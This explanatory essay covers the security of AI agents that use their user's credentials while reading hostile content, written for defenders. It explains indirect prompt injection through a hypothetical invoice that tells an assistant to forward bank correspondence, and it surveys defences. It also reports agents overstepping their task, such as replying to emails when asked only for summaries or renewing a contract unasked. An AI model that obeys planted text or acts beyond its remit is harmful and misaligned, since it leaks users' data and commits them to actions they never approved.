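# AI agents that hold user credentials and read hostile content: how the security risk differs from conventional software

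## How conventional programs and AI agents handle input and authority

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program carries out the actions the model proposes and returns the results to it as text. Companies sell agents that sort mail, browse the web, write and run code, and handle workplace documents. Such an agent usually has to log in to its user's accounts and read material that strangers wrote, such as incoming mail, web pages or comments on a software project. Security engineers have long experience with programs that log in for a user and with programs that read hostile files. An agent does both, and a language model chooses each of its steps by predicting text. An attacker who can only email the user can therefore try to influence what the agent does with the user's accounts. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker's text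 arrives through material the agent reads rather than through the user's instructions.

### One turn of the loop

A hypothetical mail assistant works for the office manager of a small firm. It has tools to search her mailbox, read and send messages, and open web pages. She types, "List the invoices that came in today and say when each is due."

The surrounding program, called the harness, combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the manager's request into a single sequence of text. The model receives only this sequence, called the context window, and predicts its next output from it. The first output is a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names the search tool and supplies the word "invoice" and today's date. The harness recognises the format, sends the search to the mail server with proof that it may act for the manager, and gets back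 a list of messages. It appends the list to the context window and runs the model again. The next output may be a call to read the first message on the list. The loop continues until the model produces an ordinary reply instead of a tool call, and the harness shows that reply to the manager.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, define agents in much the same way, as models that repeatedly call tools on a user's behalf. The model cannot directly affect anything outside its context window, so ordinary code could always intervene between its output and the resulting action, though it may not. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security staff, warns that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent. Isolation depends on the environment in which the harness runs and the controls built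 around it.

The proof that the harness attaches is a credential, which is anything a service accepts as evidence of authority, such as a password. A session cookie is a string that a website gives the browser after login. The browser returns it with each later request so that the site keeps treating the requests as the user's. OAuth is a widely used standard for delegating access. An OAuth access token is a string that a service issues to a program, with the user's consent, so that the program can use the account without knowing the password. A credential's scope is the set of operations and data it permits. For example, a token might allow a program only to read mail, or to both read and send it. The mail assistant's token allows both. An agent that controls a browser in which the user has already logged in typically uses her session cookies, which often let it do everything she can do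 on the site.

The glossary of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting a party access to certain information. When the assistant presents its token, the mail server can establish whose account the request concerns and whether the token's scope covers the request, but it cannot tell what prompted it.

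### The same errand in a conventional program

The firm could have given this job to a mail filter, a small program that applies fixed rules. The filter checks whether the sender is on a list of suppliers, opens the attachment, looks for an amount after the words "Total due" and a date in a known format, copies both into a spreadsheet, and moves the message to a folder. If an attachment does not match these patterns, the filter leaves it for a person.

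The filter can perform only the operations in its code. The code contains no instruction to send mail, so nothing in an email can make the filter send any. The filter checks its input against a grammar, which describes the forms valid input may take, and skips text that fits none of them. Its permissions go to code that is known and has a known purpose. The administrator can let it read messages, move them and write to one spreadsheet, and a reviewer can check those permissions against the code line by line.

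Suppose one of the day's invoices, from a plausible supplier, has a request in small type at the foot of the page. The request is for any AI assistant that processes the document to forward all recent messages about bank details to an outside address so that the payment can go through. The filter extracts the total and the date and skips the rest, so the spreadsheet is the same as it would have been without the request.

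*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) contrasts AI agents with microservices, the small networked programs that firms combine into large online systems. According to the paper, a microservice's behavior is fixed when it is compiled, its logic is clearly separated from the data it processes, and it calls other services through typed interfaces with validated message formats and credentials of limited scope.

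That picture is somewhat idealised, because conventional programs sometimes execute what they were only supposed to read. In SQL injection, for example, text an attacker types into a web form becomes part of a database command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security firms, cites the remedies engineers found for such faults. Prepared statements keep a database command separate from the values inserted into it, and the no-execute bit, a marker in the processor's memory management, prevents the machine from running a region of memory that holds data.

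Some conventional software also takes in new code by design. A web page may load third-party scripts each time someone opens it. Christodorescu and colleagues list the controls that browsers apply to such scripts: a policy on which scripts may load, a restriction on which page data they can reach, isolated frames for outside content, and a check that a script has not changed since the developer approved it. These controls work because a script usually comes from an explicit address and the browser can confine it once it arrives. Agents lack both advantages, according to the same researchers, because the origin of an instruction in the context window is hard to assess and the instruction can be confined only probabilistically, if at all.

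### The principles behind the conventional design

The mail filter's safety rests on ideas from the early 1970s, when the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) started from a malicious user who already has legitimate access, against whom defenses that only keep outsiders out are useless. It proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The list is in effect a table, with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the permitted operations in the cells.

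Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that carries out these checks. It must resist tampering, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, fell well short of these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, including while it worked on the program's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the mechanism either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

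Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the opening section of their paper. Four of them matter most for agents:

- Least privilege: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.
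- Complete mediation: the system must check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder add that this requires a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request.
- Economy of mechanism: the protective parts should be as small and simple as possible. Normal use seldom exercises an improper access path, so a flaw there comes to light only when somebody inspects the design.
- Fail-safe defaults: the system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. A mistake that wrongly refuses access soon draws a complaint, whereas a mistake that wrongly allows it may go unnoticed.

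A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Anything outside the base can fail or turn hostile without defeating the system's security goals. Keeping the base small is worth considerable effort because every part added to it must also work correctly.

Practitioners have followed these principles unevenly. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of the profession, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". The systems agents now connect to therefore do not fully follow the classical design. If a mail service offers only broad permissions, for example, an agent that uses it gets broad permissions.

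### The invoice reaches the agent

The manager's assistant, working through the same morning's mail, calls the tool that reads the doctored invoice. The harness places the full text, including the small type, in the context window. The line about bank details is then in the same sequence as the manager's request, and the model cannot reliably tell instructions from content. It may next output a search for "bank details", then a call to send the results to the outside address. Both calls are well formed. The harness attaches the token, the mail server accepts it because it is valid and has sufficient scope, and the messages leave the firm. Nobody has stolen a password or exploited a programming error. It is also quite possible that the model ignores the line and lists the invoice with the others, and the manager never learns that anything was wrong with it.

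Three properties separate the assistant from the filter: it reads hostile content, decides probabilistically, and holds credentials. Each property invalidates an assumption that conventional security relies on.

**It reads hostile content.** The filter also receives text from strangers, but that text can only supply values to operations a programmer has already chosen, whereas text that an agent reads can influence which operations it performs. Forough and colleagues describe the language model as the agent's control plane, the part that determines which tools run and which data they fetch, and note that a malicious document can redirect it without crossing any authentication boundary. Developers cannot prevent this simply by forbidding the model to act on anything it reads, because much of an agent's usefulness comes from doing so. For example, an agent learns how to use a new tool from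 the tool's documentation, which is also outside text. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise a reported software problem. It finds that the report depends on another one and summarises both, which would please most users.

**It decides probabilistically.** A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and the software around it usually picks among them with some randomness, so the same context can lead to different tool calls. Switching off the randomness would make the output repeatable, but reviewers still couldn't predict it from the code, because no programmer wrote a rule for what happens when an invoice contains a certain sentence. Conventional practice assumes that somebody can establish in advance what a program will do with its permissions. On Android, for example, an app's developer selects from a fixed set of permissions,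 the user sees the selection, and an analyst can examine the code to find out why the app needs each one.

An agent has no fixed program to examine, and the permissions it should have depend on the user's current request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to comment that the work is done on issue 745 on GitLab, a site that hosts software projects. The least privilege for this task is access to that page and its comment box, and nothing else in the user's session. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change. By then the context window already holds text from strangers, so a model working out the new permissions would have the attacker's text in its input.

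The assumption fails even without an attacker. OpenAI describes a hypothetical agent that processes invoices, notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the permitted limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to make. Conventional software would have stopped, because a renewal lies outside its rules.

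An AI agent holds its user's credentials. A service that receives a valid credential and a permitted operation generally treats the request as coming from the account's owner or a program doing what the owner wants. Defenders have therefore put much of their effort into keeping attackers from obtaining credentials. The attacker in the invoice case never needs the token, because the assistant uses it for him. This makes the assistant a confused deputy, a program induced to use its authority for someone who lacks it. The older check, as Anderson formulated it, helps little here. It limits a program to references that an external authority has approved for the program's user. The manager may read her mail and send it to anyone, so the assistant stays within this rule when it sends her correspondence to a stranger.

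The danger comes from combining hostile input, access to accounts, and behavior that engineers can't inspect the way they inspect ordinary code. A chatbot that reads the invoice but has no access to any account can mislead the manager, but any harm depends on what she does next. An assistant that holds her token but reads only her own notes may make mistakes, but outsiders can't use those notes to steer it. Mail servers have wide authority over their users' mailboxes and handle hostile messages all day, but they do so with code that engineers can inspect.

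In the assistant described here, only the model's tendency to disregard text like the line of small type keeps that line from triggering the send operation. This makes the model part of the trusted computing base, whether or not anyone intended it, and Christodorescu and colleagues observe that many AI systems have this structure. A large language model plainly fails Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse and test the mechanism completely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes to take the model out of the base and treat it as an operating system treats an unknown process, with a reference monitor outside the model that decides whether to allow each action. The position paper acknowledges that a monitor can still enforce a policy that differs from the one the user had in mind. To stop the forwarded mail, the monitor must already have a rule that a request to list due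 dates does not include permission to send messages to strangers, and the manager's request did not mention sending at all.

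## Why a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The small type on the doctored invoice is an instruction inside material that the manager wanted the assistant to treat as data. Databases had the same problem for years, until programmers adopted a complete fix, but it relies on a property of databases that language models do not have.

### SQL injection and its remedy

Suppose the firm keeps its invoices in a database and runs a web page where a supplier can type its name and see its own invoices. SQL is the language in which programs give commands to a database. A careless program builds the command by pasting whatever the visitor typed between two quotation marks. For a supplier called Hartley, it sends this:

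`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'Hartley'`

An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` into the same box, and the program sends this:

`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The quotation mark after the x closes the name early, so the rest of the attacker's text becomes part of the command. Because 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the page shows the attacker all the firm's invoices. The database worked correctly, but it received one string, and nothing in that string marked which characters came from the programmer and which from the attacker.

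A parameterised query, also called a prepared statement, sends the command and the data separately. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the supplier's name, `SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?`. The database parses this and fixes what the command will do, which is compare the supplier column with a single value. The program then sends the name, which the database never parses as SQL. If the attacker types the same text as before, the database searches for a supplier with that name and finds none. No value can alter the command, so nobody has to anticipate or recognise the attack. The protection covers only the places where the programmer used a placeholder, and it does not check that a value is true.

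Processors apply a comparable rule to memory. In a buffer overflow, a program copies input into a space too small for it, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. An attacker can put machine instructions in the input and use the overflow to make the program jump to them. Under the W⊕X rule, a region of memory may be writable or executable but not both. Input has to go into writable memory, so the processor will not run it.

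*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that attackers got around this rule by chaining together fragments of code that were already in executable memory. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, count roughly three decades between the discovery of buffer overflows and a mature defence. That defence also needed randomised memory layouts and programming languages that prevent the overflow. Still, W⊕X and the parameterised query both work on the channel through which input arrives, so their guarantees do not depend on what the input contains.

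### How a prompt becomes one sequence

The harness keeps a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool. A software library joins the messages into one string, with special markers where each message begins and ends, and splits the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "send" gets the same embedding whether the manager typed it or a stranger put it in an invoice.

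The model processes these embeddings in layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every position in the sequence with a weighted sum of what stands at that position and the earlier ones. Pant and colleagues split this sum by origin. In simplified form, the update at the position from which the model predicts its next output is

$$h = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_j W h_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_j W h_j$$

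where T is the set of positions holding trusted text, U is the set holding untrusted text, α_j is the weight on position j, and W is a matrix fixed in training. The same W applies on both sides. If every weight in the second sum were zero, the model could not use the invoice at all. Otherwise the stranger's text enters the calculation that selects the next tool call, through the same route as the manager's request.

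The markers in a prompt carry information about who wrote each part. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecPO* that a well-written library prevents text inside a message from becoming a genuine marker or changing the message's role. Pant and colleagues' objection that an attacker can forge a marker by typing it, since it is a token like any other, therefore applies only to careless software. In this respect, a prompt resembles a parameterised query more than the usual comparison suggests. But a database's parser cannot treat a parameter as part of the command, whereas a model has only learned from examples that text in one role usually deserves different treatment from text in another. An attacker can therefore sometimes succeed with text that merely looks like a marker.

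In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to measure how much role markers affect the role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then gave the model text written in the style of one role but marked as another. The classifier's output mostly matched the style rather than the marker, so a tool result phrased like a user's request usually registered inside the model as a user's request.

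Sometimes the fault is in the harness, not the model. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks in which the harness copies outside text into a higher-ranked message.

### The argument of the National Cyber Security Centre

In December 2025, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre published a blog post by David C, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns about comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. He explains that databases and processors handle instructions and data differently, so a remedy can enforce that difference and remove the fault at its root. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Detecting injections, training models to prefer genuine instructions and highlighting the data are all attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. He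 concludes that prompt injection may well never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

He would rather have developers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and choose another technology where the remaining risk is too high. He also expects a wave of attacks similar to SQL injection's if firms build language models into most applications without designing for the problem. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010 after SQL had become part of many websites, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

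David C describes how models work and draws an inference from that description. The description fits ordinary models, but the inference is weaker, and he hedges it with "very possible" and "good chance". He offers no proof and no experiments of his own. His list of research approaches also omits models that encode instructions and data differently, which are the most direct attempt to add the missing distinction.

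### Marking, ranking and encoding

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023, and serious attempts to build a boundary between instructions and data began in 2024.

The simplest defences change only the text the model reads. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three of them in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Delimiting puts symbols before and after the untrusted document and tells the model to obey nothing between them. An attacker who learns the symbols can write the closing one and put instructions after it. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with a rare character, which marks the text throughout. Encoding uses a scheme such as base64 to turn the document into strings of letters and digits that a strong model can still read. The researchers preferred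 encoding for capable models, but GPT-3.5 did noticeably worse at ordinary tasks when it had to decode the text first. Datamarking and encoding cut the share of attacks that succeeded from about half to a few per cent or less, but the test attacks were variations on one simple demand and nobody had adapted them to the defences.

Google later tried a version that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this helped mainly because it broke up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection. That is less reassuring than the explanation the method's designers expected, because the markers seem to have garbled the attack more than they showed the model where the text came from.

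A second approach trains the model to rank instructions by source. OpenAI researchers proposed such an instruction hierarchy in 2024, with system messages above user messages and tool results at the bottom. The company has since placed developer messages between system and user messages. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the current rule, which starts with all possible responses and narrows the set with each role's instructions, from the highest role to the lowest. If a role's instructions would leave the set empty, the model should ignore them. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the user's request.

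The manager asked for a list of due dates, and the small type in the invoice contains an instruction to forward some messages. The assistant can do both, so under this definition the rule literally requires it to forward the messages unless a higher-ranking message says not to follow instructions in tool results.

To train a model to follow the ranking, Guo and colleagues used a second model to write low-ranking messages meant to make the first violate a high-ranking instruction. The second model tries these messages on the first and revises them within a fixed budget. A short program then grades whether the response followed the high-ranking instruction. Some tasks penalise needless refusal, since a model could otherwise score well by refusing whenever a password comes up. The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, but did not improve how it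 resolved conflicts between system and developer messages.

Other work finds that the ranking models learn is brittle or too coarse. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that give too much weight to the lower-ranking request. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that training covers fewer than five ranks, while an agent may draw on a much wider range of sources.

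Chen and colleagues use a narrower split, with one role for trusted requests and another for untrusted data. They found a flaw in the method behind Meta-SecAlign, until then the best-defended model. That method rewards the model for answering the user and not the injection, but also penalises it for straying from the original model's behaviour on the same injected text. The original model is easy to hijack, so the penalty preserves some of the behaviour that the training is supposed to remove. Their replacement compares the new model with the way the original responds to a clean copy:

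$$\pi_{\text{reference}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{injected}}) = \pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here π stands for a model's probabilities over responses. The trainers have the clean copy because they made the injected text from it. Combined with training on much stronger attacks, this method reduced the attack success rate on one agent test from 78.8% to 8.8% when the attacker had 800 tries per task.

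The third approach alters the model itself. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives each token a different embedding when it arrives as data. It splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Further training teaches the model that rotated embeddings mark data. The surrounding software decides which text to rotate based on where it came from, so nothing an attacker writes can change whether it is rotated.

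Zverev and colleagues assessed the result with a measure from *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024). The test places an unrelated instruction in the instruction part of the prompt and then in the data part, and a model scores well if it obeys the instruction only when it appears in the instruction part. None of the nine models tested in that paper did this reliably. Rotation raised scores by 12 to 44 percentage points over ordinary training, without adversarial examples. Even so, more than a quarter of the injections in one set still succeeded. The models trained with rotation were fairly small and were tested on single prompts, not as agents working through a long task.

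Two more recent designs modify attention. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) labels each embedding with its source and adjusts attention accordingly, but does not separate instructions from data when both have the same level of trust. *Heads of Security* (2026) changes how the model divides attention between trusted and untrusted tokens, and cautions that somebody must still decide which sources to trust.

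### Whether a boundary could be learned or built

Some researchers go further than the NCSC and claim that no amount of training can produce a reliable boundary. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that if a system distinguishes commands from data only by learned judgment on a single stream of tokens, some attacker text will pass as a command with non-zero probability. That condition is very easy to meet, because a model that samples its output normally gives every possible output some probability, including one that forwards an email without being asked.

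Pant and colleagues offer a more detailed proof. Its first part concerns how well anyone could recover the origin of a text from the model's internal state. With both origins equally likely, the smallest achievable error is

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - TV)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of states and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Any overlap leaves some error. For single words the overlap is plain, since 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also turn up in ordinary user messages. Deeper in the network, where markers and context have had their effect, Pant and colleagues simply assume it. They support the assumption with measurements on a small Llama model, but the statistic they used can be low even for distributions that never overlap.

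The second part is that training covers a finite number of wordings, while an attacker can choose from an unlimited number. Good behavior on the wordings covered in training therefore does not guarantee good behavior on the others. This is correct, and it is true of anything engineers know only through testing. But the proof then concludes that the model must fail on some untested wording, which does not follow. The proof's security property also does not ensure security, because it requires only that the model's decisions stay the same when the wording changes and the meaning does not. An assistant that forwarded the bank correspondence however the request was phrased would satisfy it.

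A model might therefore learn a boundary that isn't built in, but the performance of trained defenses gives better grounds for pessimism. Meta-SecAlign's developers reported single-digit percentage success rates for fixed attacks, but attackers who later adapted to it succeeded more than 95% of the time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade separation inside the model. However, results from Chen and colleagues show that a learned boundary can become much stronger with no noticeable loss on ordinary tasks, though it still sometimes fails. Christodorescu and colleagues ask whether anyone could build memory protection on a no-execute bit that worked only with some probability.

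Pant and colleagues accept that their theorem does not cover boundaries that are built into a system rather than learned. They exempt models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, models that block attention between the two, and systems in which an outside mechanism authorises actions. They also count ASIDE as an example of the separation they call for, but its own results hardly support that. An attacker cannot change ASIDE's label, but the network has to learn what to do with it, and injections still succeed. A parameterised query not only labels a value but also fixes what the value can affect.

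A model could have that stronger property if its design kept untrusted text out of every computation that chooses an action, but the agent could then never act on what it reads. Designs that isolate untrusted text outside the model try to preserve more of that ability. An unbreakable boundary inside a useful model may be possible, but nobody has shown one, so the practical position for someone deciding what an assistant may log in to is close to the NCSC's.

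### What perfect separation would leave open

Even a model that never obeyed an instruction in its data would leave two problems.

Agents have to follow some of the instructions they find in data. A coding agent that connects a shop's website to a payment service, for example, may have to take steps the user has never heard of, because the service's documentation requires them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* divides the task into finding the new instructions in the data and deciding which of them to follow. Conventional programs have rules for the second step, such as control-flow integrity, which limits where a running program may jump, but agents have no equivalent.

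Much of the research excludes this difficulty by definition. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent already knows which inputs to trust, and they exclude cases where it should follow instructions in the data. These assumptions are reasonable for an assistant that only summarises email, but they do not help a coding agent, because false steps in documentation look like true ones and arrive through the same channel.

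The second problem is that data can mislead an agent even if it doesn't contain an instruction. If an attacker changes the account number on an otherwise genuine invoice and the manager asks her assistant to pay it, the assistant does what she asked and the money goes to the attacker. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a similar example. A user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, but an attacker has planted a "Correction" to the total. The agent picks the right tool and recipient but transfers the wrong amount.

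Models appear to be worse at resisting false facts than at resisting open commands. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks on systems that draft compliance documents. Attempts to override the model's instructions often failed, whereas false facts succeeded nearly every time against most models and almost half the time against the most robust one. A plausible reason is that a false fact presented as a correction looks like normal use, since people do tell models when a figure is out of date.

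In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) consider someone who emails an agent to request a travel refund and claims that the department head has approved it. The agent should act on the request if the claim is true, but doing so completes the attack if the claim is false. A defence that disregards all outside claims would block the refund even when it is legitimate. They use this example to argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also stopping some honest requests.

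One experiment used 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which either claimed that somebody had authorised the assistant to reply or made no such claim. Meta's injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, told the two versions apart about as well as chance, which is unsurprising because an email does not show whether its own claims are true. In a further test, the user asked only for a summary, but Meta's open model Llama 3.3 replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority and 50% of the others. A version of the model trained to resist injection replied to 88% and 85% respectively. Reply rates differed by only 3 to 4 percentage points between the two kinds of email, so the false claim explains little of this behaviour. The main problem was that the models went beyond what the user had asked for, and training against injected commands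 did not correct that.

The impossibility argument holds only while the agent cannot check the claim, and the same is true for people. A clerk can also be deceived into paying a convincing false invoice, and the mail filter described earlier would copy the altered account number into its spreadsheet. Unlike the filter, the agent may also be able to make the payment before anybody has looked at the spreadsheet. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* recommends giving a system several independent sources to compare. For the invoice, that means checking the account number against the one the firm has used before, and telephoning the supplier if the two differ.

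## Why a valid credential does not show whose request is being carried out

The mail server forwards the bank correspondence because the assistant's token is valid. Decades before language models existed, programmers were already mistaking a program's valid authority for proof of whose request it was carrying out. They found remedies, but these rely on conditions that agents do not meet.

### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

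The standard example comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). About eleven years earlier, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept a statistics file in SYSX that recorded which language features customers used, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

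The billing records were in SYSX too. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked that the compiler held the licence and then opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and each new one would require another change to the compiler. The code that wrote the output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write in SYSX.

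According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a particular write. This is ambient authority, which applies to every request a program makes without the request naming a permission. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, so an attempt to open the billing file on the customer's authority would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority in the system did not concern files.

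Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and grants the right to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer who may not write to the billing file has no capability for that file to give the compiler. The compiler holds a separate capability for the statistics file, which its code uses only for statistics. Each write therefore carries its own permission, and the operating system no longer needs to check what the compiler may do in general. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller and colleagues, 2003) argues that a system cannot prevent confused deputies unless programs have to select the authority they use for each access.

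### Cross-site request forgery

Web browsers reproduced the fault with cookies, in an attack called cross-site request forgery. Suppose the manager has logged in to her bank and then opens a malicious page in another tab. The page contains a hidden payment form, already filled in, and a script that submits it to the bank. In the simplest case, the browser attaches the bank's cookie, as it does to any request for that site. The bank then receives a payment order in the manager's valid session, with a payee and an amount that the attacker chose.

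Websites fixed this with anti-forgery tokens. When the bank sends the manager its payment form, it includes a long random value tied to her session, and it rejects any submission without that value. The malicious page can make her browser send a request, but it cannot read the value from the bank's form. The cookie identifies the account, and the random value shows that the request came through the bank's own page.

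That second fact is good evidence of the manager's wishes only if nobody else operates the page in her browser. Hossen (2026) points out in *The Agent Clicks Approve* that an agent working there opens the bank's genuine form and submits it with the correct value. Hossen considers clickjacking a closer comparison. In that attack, a malicious site loads the genuine page in a disguised frame, so that the user's own click lands on a real button. Sites prevent this by forbidding other sites to frame their pages, but that does not affect an agent that opens the page directly.

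### Over-privileged agents and misdirected agents

Tymshare's customer lacked a right that the compiler had. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define confused deputy attacks on agents by the same condition. They write R for the set of permitted accesses, so that a pair (a, b) in R means that a may access b. An attack occurs when the agent accesses a target and

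$$(s_{\text{user}}, s_{\text{target}}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in R$$

where s_user is the authenticated user who started the task. In their example, an employee asks a company's agent to show her everyone's salary. She has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it performs administrative tasks there, and it answers using its own rights. This agent is over-privileged relative to the person who asks.

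When an employee asks an agent to open a database that the agent may open but the employee may not, checking both sets of permissions stops the request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting an agent to the permissions shared by everyone in the chain of delegation behind a request. The employee is part of that chain, so the system would refuse to open the database.

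The same check does not protect against the doctored invoice. The manager holds every permission the assistant used, so the first half of the condition is false and, by this definition, no confused deputy attack occurred. The assistant is misdirected rather than over-privileged, because it has exactly her rights but uses them for whoever doctored the invoice.

Siu and colleagues classify this case separately, as indirect prompt injection. Their definition requires that the agent followed text from an unauthenticated source as an instruction, and that the resulting action does not serve the user's task. A table of permissions doesn't show where an instruction came from or whether an action serves the task. A defence would have to determine which text led the model to act and what the user wanted, and the paper treats both as ideal functions that real defences can only approximate.

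This definition also has a gap, as one of the paper's own examples shows. A user asks a cooking agent to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876". Siu and colleagues count this as a violation because only the user should choose how to pay. But their formula allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, and paying for the ingredients does serve the task. Judging the action as a whole is therefore not enough when a stranger can supply a detail such as the payment method.

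*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy more broadly, as one that uses a privilege because someone who lacks it sent a request. If an email counts as a request, this definition also covers the invoice, since its author cannot read the manager's mail and the assistant can. The two definitions differ over who counts as the requester. A service normally treats the account holder as the requester, because the credential identifies nobody else.

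### How agents come to hold authority

An agent's exposure to either fault depends partly on how it gets its authority. There are four common arrangements.

A browser agent that uses the user's session cookies can reach every site where the user is logged in, and it can usually change settings there and grant access to other people. Sites receive the same cookie whether the user or the agent clicks a button, although some also ask for a password or code before a sensitive change. Because the agent has the same rights as the user, the main danger is that hostile content will misdirect it.

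A delegated token, such as the mail assistant's, normally covers one service and a stated scope, and the service can tell which program holds it. It grants much less access than a browser session. But services commonly define scopes by type of operation, so permission to send mail usually covers every recipient.

Many agents instead use an API key, a secret string that identifies a customer or a project to a service. Developers often put the key in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Programs that the agent launches usually inherit the variable, so an agent that can run commands can often print the key. An attacker who gets the key that way can use it from another machine after the agent has stopped. The key usually represents the organisation rather than the person making the request. If several employees share the agent, the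 agent may have more access than most of them do.

Coding agents often run under the user's operating-system account. Unless confined, they can read and change any file the user can. Those files may include source code, private keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens saved by other programs, so an agent with access to the account can also obtain other kinds of credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that servers using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, frequently run with broad access to the host machine.

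One agent may combine several of these arrangements. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) notes that a program working through many steps may hold several unrelated authorities at once. A coding agent might read a stranger's bug report on a public website while holding a key to the company's cloud account. Like Tymshare's compiler, it can mix up the authorities it holds, and it has more of them.

### How agents carry data between websites

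The same-origin policy is a browser's second protection against hostile pages, and anti-forgery tokens depend on it. It prevents a script on one website from reading another site's data. An origin consists of the scheme, host name and port number in a page's address, so a script on `http://www.example.com` cannot read a page on `https://www.example.com`, because the schemes differ. The policy does not stop people from copying text from one site and pasting it into another.

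An agent reads pages much as a person does, but it moves their contents automatically, as a script would. It keeps what it has read in its context window when it goes to the next site. Even if the browser enforces the same-origin policy on every script, the agent can still carry content between sites this way.

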